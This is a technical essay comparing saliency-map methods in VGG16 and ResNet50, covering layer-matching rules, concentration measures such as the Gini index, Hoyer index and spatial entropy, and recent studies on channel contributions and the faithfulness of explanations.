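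Relevance propagation can also fail DiFull. Rao and colleagues added a layer with two extra units that collect the activations of the disconnected photographs with opposite signs. The two units cancel in the next layer, so the network's outputs don't change. But the positive-only rule ignores the negative unit, so it sent almost all the relevance to photographs that could not affect the score.

### Four ways to pair layers

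The grid tests use more than one definition of "the same layer" across networks. The middle layers of VGG19 and ResNet152 both have a 28×28 grid for an ordinary 224×224 photograph, but VGG19's chosen layer comes after 56% of its convolutions, while ResNet152 has used 23% of its convolutions by the end of its 28×28 stage. The depth curves align the networks by fraction of depth instead, and halfway along them VGG19 has a 56×56 grid and ResNet152 a 14×14 grid. This mismatch doesn't affect the comparison of methods within each network, but it would mislead anyone who used the curves to compare VGG with ResNet.

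The choice of matching rule matters for the end of block3 in ResNet50, the last layer with a 14×14 grid. Four rules differ in which VGG16 layers they pair with it, or in the reason for the pairing.

Layers can be matched by their fractional depth in each network. Block3 ends at the 40th of ResNet50's 49 convolutions (excluding those on the shortcuts), or 82% of the way through. In VGG16, this falls between the 10th convolution (77%) and the 11th (85%), slightly closer to the 11th. If we also count the fully connected layers, Block3 ends at layer 40 of 50, or 80%. The same fraction of VGG16's 16 layers is 12.8, so the closest match becomes the 13th convolution.

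VGG16 has a native 14×14 grid at the output of its fourth max-pooling layer and at convolutions 11, 12 and 13. Matching the end of this stage to the end of ResNet50's 14×14 stage selects convolution 13.

Matching layers by the number of downsampling steps gives the same result here as matching them by grid size, because both networks have halved the grid four times by this point. The two rules can differ for other networks. AlexNet, for example, reaches a 13×13 grid in only three steps because its first convolution has a stride of 4.

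A layer with a kernel k cells wide widens the receptive field by (k − 1) · j pixels, where j is the distance in the image between neighbouring cells of its input. In PyTorch's version of ResNet50, the receptive field is 11 pixels wide after the max-pooling layer, 35 after block1, 91 after block2 and 267 after block3. No convolution in VGG16 matches the end of block3, because even the last one has a receptive field of only 196 pixels. VGG16's last max-pooling layer reaches 212 pixels, a figure also given in *Automatic diagnosis and classification of breast surgical samples with dynamic full-field OCT*, which uses VGG16. The closest match in ResNet50 to VGG16's last convolution is the fourth of the six residual blocks in block3, which reaches 203 pixels.

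The receptive field is only an upper limit on the input area that can affect a unit, particularly in ResNet50, where a signal that takes every shortcut reaches the end of block3 from a patch just 11 pixels wide.

### The rule can reverse the result

Muşat and Andonie's spatial entropy measurements on the beaver photographs show the effect. Lower values mean smoother maps, which tend to look more focused. Block3 scores 0.457. As before, conv1 to conv13 in the table are assumed to be VGG16's convolutions in order.

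| Rule | What it holds constant | Partner in VGG16 | VGG16 entropy | Smoother network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of convolutions | share of convolutions already applied | 11th convolution | not listed (10th: 0.549, 12th: 0.511) | probably ResNet50 |
| Fraction of all layers with weights | share of those layers already applied | 13th convolution | 0.421 | VGG16 |
| Native grid | number of cells and image area per cell | 11th to 13th convolutions | 0.511 at the 12th, 0.421 at the 13th | depends on the convolution |
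| Downsampling steps | number of times the grid has shrunk | 11th to 13th convolutions | as above | depends on the convolution |
| Receptive field | largest area that can affect a value | none (nearest: last max-pooling) | 0.313 | VGG16 |

Counting the fully connected layers can change the answer. The kangaroo photographs show the same pattern, with and without fine-tuning. If the row labelled "conv14" is the last convolution, its entropy of 0.387 means VGG16 is still smoother than ResNet50 at the end of the 14×14 stage.

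A fifth rule, common in practice, is to compare the last layers before the classifier, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) does with Grad-CAM. These layers have the same role in both networks but different grids. Under this rule, ResNet50 is smoother, at 0.285 against 0.421 for VGG16.

For measures that change with grid size, such as spatial entropy, matching layers by their native grid is the most defensible choice. Matching by fraction of depth is suited to assessing how much of the network a map leaves unexplained, but even then it treats a 1×1 convolution and a 3×3 convolution as equal steps.

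Comparing layers with the same grid size still doesn't isolate what the networks have learned. At the end of the 14×14 stage, VGG16 has the smoother map when both networks are trained, by 0.421 to 0.457, but ResNet50 has the smoother map when both are untrained, by 0.340 to 0.404.

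## Concentration over channels instead of places

A layer's evidence for a class can be concentrated in a few places on the grid or in a few of its channels. Saliency maps show only the places, because they add up the channels. Two studies from 2026 looked at the channels. In ResNet50, the channels' contributions to the class score get more concentrated with depth. In VGG16 and ResNet18, training gathers information about the classes into fewer channels, mostly in the deeper layers. We can't infer from either result whether a saliency map from those layers is concentrated.

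### Two ways to add up the same numbers

Suppose a layer has two channels and four places, and each number in the table is the amount that one channel at one place adds to the class score.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel totals | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, every place | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Both channels, one place | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |

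Adding over places gives the channel totals, and adding over channels gives the map. The first row could come from a network that recognises sheep by their pasture, using a single channel for grass. Its channel totals are as concentrated as possible, and its map is flat. The second row could come from a beak channel and an eye channel that both respond at a bird's head. Its map is as concentrated as possible, and its channel totals are flat.

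At the output of ResNet50's last block, channel k adds wₖAₖ(i,j)/49 to the class score at position (i,j), where Aₖ(i,j) is the channel's activation and wₖ is its weight for that class in the linear layer. Summing these amounts over channels gives the Grad-CAM map before its ReLU, and summing them over positions gives each channel's share of the class score.

### How contribution decomposition works

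In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured channel totals throughout ResNet50. They wanted to know how each unit affects the output, which its activation alone can't show.

Their main method is integrated gradients, extended to hidden layers. The image fades in from a baseline, such as a blank image, in ten steps. At each step t, they multiply the change in a unit's activation h by the gradient of the top class's score y, and then they add up the products:

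c ≈ Σₜ (∂y/∂h at step t) · (h at step t − h at step t−1)

Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 1 to 3 in two steps, with gradients of 2 and 0.5. The contribution is 2×1 + 0.5×2 = 3. Multiplying the final activation by the final gradient would give only 1.5, because this ignores the unit's stronger effect on the score in the first step.

With enough steps, the contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the change in the class score between the baseline and the full image. Melander and colleagues can therefore add up a channel's contributions over all places and treat the total as the channel's net effect. They did this for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

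They use one measure of sparsity, the Hoyer index. For n channels with totals cₖ, it is

Hoyer index = (√n − Σ|cₖ| / √(Σcₖ²)) / (√n − 1)

Like the Gini index, it is 0 when all channels have equal totals. It is 1 when only one channel has a nonzero total. Totals of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give (2 − 4/√10)/(2 − 1) = 0.74, compared with a Gini index of 0.625.

### Sparsity across ResNet50's layers

Melander and colleagues found that contributions were sparser over channels than activations were at every layer they examined, and that contributions became sparser deeper in the network. They show the ResNet50 values only in graphs, without exact figures. Contributions were about as sparse when computed for the top class's lead over the second-best class instead of for the top class's score.

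They don't describe how the sparsity of ResNet50's activations changes with depth. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), a study mainly of transformers, reports that layers near the output of a ResNet tend to have sparser activations than layers near the input. Within each of ResNet50's residual blocks, the first two convolutions have sparser activations than the third. But the study counts non-zero activations, which can be few either because few channels are active or because each channel is active in few places.

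In their appendix, Melander and colleagues mention an "inverted U" trend in sparsity, but they are referring to ViT-B, a vision transformer, not ResNet50. The trend they describe is also an ordinary U, since sparsity first falls and then rises towards the end of the network. In ViT-B's attention layers, the index is about 0.1 to 0.2 higher for contributions than for activations, and sometimes exceeds 0.5.

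Melander and colleagues don't report results for an untrained network, so it is hard to say how much of the ResNet50 trend comes from training. The growing number of channels is probably not the cause, because if the totals were normally distributed noise, the Hoyer index would be about 0.22 for the 256 channels of block1 and 0.21 for the 2048 channels of block4. The shrinking grid is harder to rule out. Each channel total is the sum of 3136 values in block1 but only 49 in block4, and summing more values tends to even out the differences between channels.

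The gap between contributions and activations might also appear without training. If all channels were equally active but had different gradients, the index would be 0 for their activations but not for their contributions.

### Positive and negative contributions

Channel totals can also hide large contributions to the map, because positive and negative values cancel. Suppose channel 1 contributes 4, −4, 0, 0 at four places and channel 2 contributes 1, 0, 0, 0. The map is then 5, −4, 0, 0, and nearly all of it comes from channel 1. But the channel totals are 0 and 1, so only channel 2 appears to matter.

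This kind of cancellation is likely to be most common in early layers. Melander and colleagues summed positive and negative contributions separately and found that early channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too. The link weakened with depth. They suggest that neighbouring edges and textures are strongly correlated, and that early channels need both signs to remove the overlap.

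This result also fits the earlier cat and fence example, where Grad-CAM's single weight failed for an early edge channel. Later channels more often push the score in one direction, so a single weight describes them better.

### Removing the channels behind a class

Melander and colleagues then looked for groups of channels that contribute together. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the channel totals of each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few recurring patterns. Many of the patterns it found, which they call modes, matched particular classes.

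Removing the 2% of channels selected using the two modes that best matched the class "black widow" made the network much worse at recognising black widows, but it classified other images about as well as before. With only the selected channels, the network could accurately recognise only that class. Across many classes, modes based on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes based on activations.

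Removing channels became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7, which they interpret as a possible shift in how the network represents meaning. If they number the 16 residual blocks from 0, as their appendix does, block 7 is the first in the stage block3. The grid shrinks and the number of channels doubles there, which could partly explain the increase.

### Training gathers class information in fewer channels

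*Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information* (Issitt, Merino and colleagues, 2026) compared trained networks with untrained ones by measuring the mutual information between each channel and the class labels, which is how much the channel's activation reveals about the class. If cats and dogs are equally common, a channel that is always high for cats and low for dogs carries ln 2 = 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), while a channel that behaves the same way for both carries none.

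They used Imagenette2, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged each channel over its grid before measuring anything. A channel with values 8, 0, 0, 0 therefore counts the same as one with 2, 2, 2, 2.

Trained VGG16 and ResNet18 spread the label information more unequally over their channels than the untrained copies did, especially in deeper layers. The Gini index and the share held by the top 10% of channels were both higher. Normalised entropy, which is 1 for an even spread, was only modestly lower.

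The top tenth's share, the Gini index and normalised entropy can disagree when concentration is moderate. If 10 of 100 channels hold 30% of the information and the others share the rest equally, the top tenth has three times its even share and the Gini index is 0.20. Normalised entropy is still 0.97, where 1 means a perfectly even spread.

The change in concentration over channels is better evidence of learning than the fall in spatial entropy, most of which also occurs in untrained networks. Channel concentration stayed comparatively flat in those networks. The abstract also mentions ResNet50, but Issitt and colleagues describe the concentration results only for VGG16 and ResNet18.

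Setting the informative channels to zero tested whether the networks actually use them. Accuracy fell far more than when the same number of random or uninformative channels were removed. Rescaling the remaining activations to restore the layer's overall strength made little difference, so the drop in accuracy didn't come simply from a weaker signal.

They also removed the channels that were most informative about one class at a time. These are the results for VGG16:

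| Share of the class's information removed | Channels removed | Drop in that class's accuracy | Drop with random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | typically 6–8 | about 1.5–2% | about 0.1–0.3% |
| 10% | about 14–16 | roughly twice as large | minimal |
| 30% | (not stated) | 7–19% for the most affected classes | about 0.5–1% |

Issitt and colleagues conclude that a small subset of channels carries "nearly all" of the dependence between features and labels. The table seems to support a weaker claim, at least for single classes. If the 14 to 16 most informative channels hold 10% of the information about a class, 90% would require at least nine times as many, or well over 100. If the counts refer to a single layer, this is about a quarter of the channels even in VGG16's widest layers.

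They also tested whether informative channels keep their function in another network by moving the top channels of one trained network into another with the same design but different starting weights. Accuracy fell in VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50, about as much as when they moved random channels. A channel's importance therefore depends on the layers around it.

### Features that respond in scattered places

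An important feature can be spread across an image rather than concentrated in one place. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) shows features whose responses are scattered over distant parts of an image. The study uses ResNet50 and VGG16 elsewhere, but these features come from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer.

One feature seems to represent the number three. It responds to three round objects, to two dogs with a person and to the digit 3 on a ball, but its strongest responses fall at seemingly arbitrary places. Another feature, labeled "Despair", responds most strongly at an irrelevant part of the background, although the evidence for despair is a pile of spilled pills. Such features were rare in early layers and more common in later ones.

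Kim and colleagues attribute this to self-attention, which lets every part of the image exchange information with every other part from the start. Convolutions combine only neighbouring values, so we can't assume that ResNet50 or VGG16 has features that, like "Despair", respond far from the evidence for them in the image.

Responses in a convolutional network can be scattered across an image because each channel applies the same kernel everywhere and responds wherever its pattern occurs. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) counts 127 colour detectors among the channels of a standard ResNet50. A detector for green could respond to grass, leaves and a green jacket in the same photograph. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) describes a unit in VGG19 that responds to a grid of dark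 lines anywhere in its receptive field. Another unit in the same layer responds to a circular shape only in the lower half of its receptive field.

VGG16 can also classify images from scattered evidence. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) reports that VGG16's accuracy fell from 90.1% on the original images to 79.4% when their overall layout was scrambled but their local textures remained. (These figures probably count an answer as correct if it is among the top five guesses.) A faithful saliency map for a scrambled image of a dog might have to highlight patches all over the image, even if only a few channels detected them.

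### What this means for the look of a map

If one channel dominates a Grad-CAM map, the map looks like that channel's pattern, which may cover a small spot or the whole background. If many channels contribute, the map depends on whether they respond in the same places.

Channel concentration may be more informative about class sensitivity, because classes that depend on different channels can have different maps. *CASE* (2025) compares the most salient 5% of features in the maps for a network's top two classes. In an extremely sparse final convolutional layer, most methods gave maps with little overlap. In the last layer of DenseNet201, where nearly all channels are active, most methods failed to give distinct maps. These results fit the idea, but two layers are too few to establish it, and they may differ in more than sparsity.

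Melander and colleagues also report that, within a channel, contributions are sparser across places than activations are. They support this with example maps of single channels, but sparse maps of single channels can still add up to a diffuse map. Their method computes a contribution for every channel at every place, so they could sum the contributions over channels and measure how concentrated the resulting map is at each layer. Repeating this in an untrained ResNet50 would show whether training concentrates contributions in places as well as in channels.

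## Which network gives the more concentrated final map?

VGG16's final Grad-CAM maps are more concentrated than ResNet50's, according to a November 2026 comparison that used the Gini index and Shannon entropy. ResNet50's maps are smoother, according to the spatial entropies Muşat and Andonie published in 2020. These findings are compatible because a smooth map can still cover much of the image. Neither result shows which network's map better reflects the evidence behind a classification.

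### The 2026 comparison

In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues divided ImageNet into ten sets of 80 classes, each with 104,000 training images and 4,000 test images. They trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-t from scratch on every set for 200 epochs. For the analysis, they kept three of the sets, with a wide range of accuracies, and took ten checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each network on each set. This gave 90 trained networks, with accuracies from 10% to 80%.

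Sparseness and Complexity measured how concentrated the Grad-CAM maps were at the last convolutional layer. Sparseness is the Gini index, and Complexity is the Shannon entropy of the cells' shares of the map's total. A concentrated map has high Sparseness and low Complexity.

| Network | Sparseness as accuracy rises | Complexity as accuracy rises | Concentration overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | rises substantially | falls the most | highest |
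| ResNet50 | rises less | falls moderately | in between |
| ConvNeXt-t | no clear trend | almost flat | lowest |

The results appear only as graphs, so we can't put a number on VGG16's lead. Göller and colleagues write in one place that the lead is largest at lower accuracies, but in another that it is largest late in training. The second claim fits the trends better, since Sparseness rises fastest in VGG16.

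Because the grid doesn't change during training, the rise in Sparseness is good evidence that training concentrates the final map, at least in VGG16 and ResNet50. Grad-CAM's final ReLU may account for part of the rise, though. If training makes more of the weighted sums negative, the ReLU sets more cells to zero, which raises the Gini index even if the positive part of the map keeps its shape. Measuring the maps before the ReLU would show how much of the rise it causes.

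Göller and colleagues also conclude that VGG16's explanations are less faithful to the network, but they base this on a different method, CRAFT, which finds recurring patterns, or "concepts", in the last layer's activations and scores each one by its influence on the output. As ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-t became more accurate, removing their highest-scoring concepts had a greater effect, while in VGG16 the effect stayed fairly small. The faithfulness measure for Grad-CAM showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any network, so the study doesn't show that VGG16's concentrated heatmaps are unfaithful.

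The Grad-CAM maps were unstable when the image changed slightly. VGG16's maps changed the most, followed by ResNet50's. In both networks, the maps became less stable as accuracy increased, and they became more concentrated over the same period.

### Smooth but spread out

Muşat and Andonie's final values for the beaver photographs are 0.2847 for ResNet50 and 0.3131 for VGG16. Both values come from 7×7 grids, so grid size can't explain the gap. Training may not explain it either, because the untrained copies rank in the same order.

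ResNet50's lead in smoothness is even larger over VGG16's last convolution, the layer that Göller and colleagues used.

Two simple maps on a 4×4 grid show how the measures can disagree:

| 4×4 map | Gini index | Shannon entropy | Spatial entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left quarter bright, the rest dark | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.54 |
| Left half bright, the rest dark | 0.50 | 2.08 | 0.29 |

The first map is more concentrated by both the Gini index and Shannon entropy, but the second has lower spatial entropy because its brightness doesn't vary vertically. If VGG16's maps tended to resemble the first and ResNet50's the second, that would produce both published rankings.

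A faint background could have the same effect. One of Hurley and Rickard's six criteria for measures of concentration is that adding the same amount to every value should lower the score. Adding 1 to each cell of the map 3, 1, 0, 0 gives 4, 2, 1, 1, which halves the Gini index from 0.625 to 0.31. Spatial entropy would not change, because Muşat and Andonie first rescale every map to run from 0 to 255. A weak positive score across the whole image could therefore greatly lower the Gini index of ResNet50's maps without affecting their spatial entropy. Neither paper reports whether ResNet50's maps have such a background.

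The experiments also differ in their networks and images. Göller and colleagues trained their networks on 80 classes at a time instead of 1000, and tested them on all 80 instead of on two kinds of animal.

### How much the grid matters

At its last convolution, VGG16 has four times as many cells as ResNet50 has at block4, so its maps can be more concentrated. The size of this advantage depends on the measure. Besides the Gini index, researchers use at least two other formulas under the name "sparsity" or "sparseness". *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, divides a map's maximum by its mean. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, give the formula

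S = 1 − Σ|aᵢ| / (√N · √Σaᵢ²)

where aᵢ is the value of cell i and N is the number of cells. Like the Gini index, it is 0 for an even map and close to 1 for a very concentrated one.

The next table applies these measures to the most concentrated map possible, a single bright cell, for a 224×224 image.

| Measure | VGG16, 14×14 | ResNet50, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the image covered | 0.5% | 2.0% |
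| Gini index | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| Caicedo and colleagues' sparseness | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| Maximum divided by mean | 196 | 49 |
| Shannon entropy on the native grid | 0 | 0 |
| Shannon entropy after enlargement | 5.55 | 6.93 |

Enlarging a map by copying its cells changes only the Shannon entropy. If each cell becomes m pixels, each pixel holds 1/m of the cell's share of the total, and the entropy rises by ln m. One VGG16 cell becomes 256 pixels and one ResNet50 cell becomes 1024, which gives the values in the last row.

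When the same pattern appears on both grids, each ResNet50 cell corresponds to four VGG16 cells, so the entropy of VGG16's map is higher by ln 4, or 1.39. The entropies are equal once both maps are enlarged to image size. Göller and colleagues don't say whether they used the native or enlarged maps. But this bias can't have produced their result, because on native grids it would have raised VGG16's Complexity, which was still the lowest.

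A finer grid can also outline a small patch more tightly. A block of 3×3 equally bright cells on VGG16's grid covers 4.6% of the image and has a Gini index of 0.954. On ResNet50's grid, the same block overlaps four cells wherever it lies. If all four are equally bright, they cover 8.2% of the image and the index falls to 0.918.

The grids in the 2026 study were probably finer than this, because Göller and colleagues cropped their images to 512×512 pixels. If they did the same for the test images, the last grids were 32×32 in VGG16 and 16×16 in ResNet50. The highest possible Gini indices would then be 0.999 and 0.996, almost the same. ConvNeXt-t shrinks the image by the same factor as ResNet50 but had less concentrated maps, so grid size can't explain the whole ranking. Averaging VGG16's maps over 2×2 blocks before scoring them would show how much of its lead over ResNet50 depends on the finer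 grid.

### Do the networks rely on the same pixels?

One map could also be more concentrated because the network actually uses a smaller part of the image. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) compares the pixels that matter to VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet50. Its version of relevance propagation leaves out the division by a unit's total input, a step that can produce huge scores when that total is close to zero. The paper applies this method to 2000 images, two for each ImageNet class.

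Nyiri and Gibaru kept the pixels most relevant to one network, turned the rest black and gave the result to another network. VGG16 and VGG19 could generally use each other's pixels. But the VGG networks were only 82% accurate when given the 99% of pixels most relevant to ResNet50, compared with the roughly 90% that Nyiri and Gibaru assumed for complete images. They conclude that VGG networks and ResNet50 use different pixels.

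The 82% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Blackening 1% of a 224×224 image adds about 500 black dots, which could cause misclassifications wherever they fall. The paper doesn't include a comparison with 500 randomly chosen pixels, which would have tested this. The 90% baseline is also doubtful, because it matches VGG16's accuracy when any of its top five predictions counts. When only the top prediction counts, VGG16 gets about 72% of ImageNet validation images right.

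Nyiri and Gibaru also counted how often the networks chose the same class:

| Pair of networks | Images given the same class | Share of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 and VGG19 | 1464 | 73% |
| VGG16 and ResNet50 | 1178 | 59% |
| VGG19 and ResNet50 | 1194 | 60% |

They take these counts as confirmation, but the counts show only that VGG16 and ResNet50 often behave differently, not where in the image the difference arises. Two networks can use the same pixels and still give different outputs.

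From looking at the maps, Nyiri and Gibaru suggest that ResNet50 relies on "blobs/areas" and VGG networks on protruding or curved shapes. This would fit the other results, since broad areas would give smooth, spread-out maps and distinctive shapes would give smaller bright patches. However, the suggestion is based on pixel-level maps and isn't supported by measurements, so it is at best a plausible explanation for the difference between the Grad-CAM maps.

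### Do the maps change with the class?

A concentrated map does little to explain a particular class if it looks the same for every class. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer tested for this by measuring how much the most salient 5% of pixels overlapped between the maps for a network's two most likely classes. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. This is a lenient standard, because two random sets of pixels that size would overlap by only about 5%.

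They used up to 1000 correctly classified ImageNet images per network. The networks included ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | fail | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights positive gradients differently. CASE, the paper's own method, finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients, and removes the part of the target's gradient that overlaps with that average.

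Grad-CAM failed the test in both networks, with a p-value of 1 in each, so the concentration of its final map isn't evidence that the map is specific to the class. But a large overlap isn't always an error, because the two most likely classes may be similar breeds of dog, and there may be evidence for both in the same face. The grid also limits the test. 5% of a 7×7 map is only about two and a half cells, so two maps that share their brightest cell will overlap substantially.

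Williamson and colleagues also removed the most salient 5% of pixels and measured the drop in the network's confidence. With Grad-CAM, the average drop was 13.6 percentage points in ResNet-50 and 13.3 in VGG-19. By this measure, the most salient pixels matter about equally to the two networks.

### Is a more concentrated map better?

The best argument for concentrated maps is that they are easier to read. *Explaining What Machines See* argues that they give a viewer less information to process, which makes an explanation clearer and can increase trust. Suwal and colleagues add that people often base decisions on a few cues, so a map with few bright areas may be closer to how a person would explain a choice.

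Evidence from users is harder to interpret. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks on deliberately misleading images and, in one version, also blurred the activations of an early layer. The 65 participants in a user study rated the maps from the blurred version as more sufficient and trustworthy. These maps were concentrated, but blurring hardly changed their Gini index. On CIFAR-10, for example, the index for plain gradient maps was 0.49 with normal training, 0.68 with misleading images and 0.67 with blurring added. Something other than concentration, such as smoother shapes, probably contributed to the ratings.

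Their results also show that a network can produce more concentrated maps without being more accurate. Training on misleading images made the maps more concentrated but reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 90.9% to 80.5%. In the 2026 comparison of VGG16 and ResNet50, by contrast, concentration and accuracy rose together.

Williamson and colleagues cite HIVE, a study that found visual explanations can increase people's trust even when the model is wrong. A clear, compact highlight could make this worse if it makes the model seem more certain than a diffuse one would.

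Caicedo and colleagues tested directly whether concentrated maps show what matters to the network. They compared four methods on four small networks, including ResNet-18 but neither VGG16 nor ResNet50. They covered the most salient patches first and measured the fall in the class's probability. A higher deletion score is better here, unlike in the deletion scores described earlier. The deletion scores below are averaged over 12 combinations of network and dataset, and the sparseness scores over nine of those 12.

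| Method | Sparseness | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 0.69 | 0.582 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.45 | 0.614 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 | 0.604 |
| NObSP-CAM | 0.43 | 0.600 |

Eigen-CAM had the most concentrated maps in every combination and the lowest deletion score in ten of the twelve. The more favourable of the two exceptions was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where it had the highest deletion score, 0.647 against 0.629 for Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM generally gets this result because it finds the strongest shared pattern in a layer's activations without using the class score, so its map is the same for every class. That pattern is often the main object, but it need not be the evidence for the class. Caicedo and colleagues conclude that sparseness describes the shape of an explanation and not its correctness.

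These results show that a large gain in concentration can come with no gain in faithfulness, but the differences in deletion score are too small to show that concentration makes maps worse. Suwal and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they removed weights from ResNet-18. Integrated gradients maps were most concentrated after they removed about 20% of the weights, when faithfulness had hardly changed. Faithfulness was highest after they removed 50% to 70%, when the maps looked noisier.

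For these reasons, *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a new version of integrated gradients, reports the Gini index only as a descriptive statistic and leaves it out of the tests of faithfulness. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that a map can fall on the object without reflecting what the network used, so the same caution applies to localisation.

Even when a network is more accurate, it is still necessary to check where its maps fall. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks, including ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, on pets and chest X-rays. Deeper networks usually didn't localise better, and some networks classified well even though almost none of their maps' scores fell in the annotated area. For Grad-CAM, the coarse grid may be part of the problem. In the X-rays of collapsed lungs,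 the annotated area averages 709 pixels, while one cell of ResNet50's final grid covers 1024.
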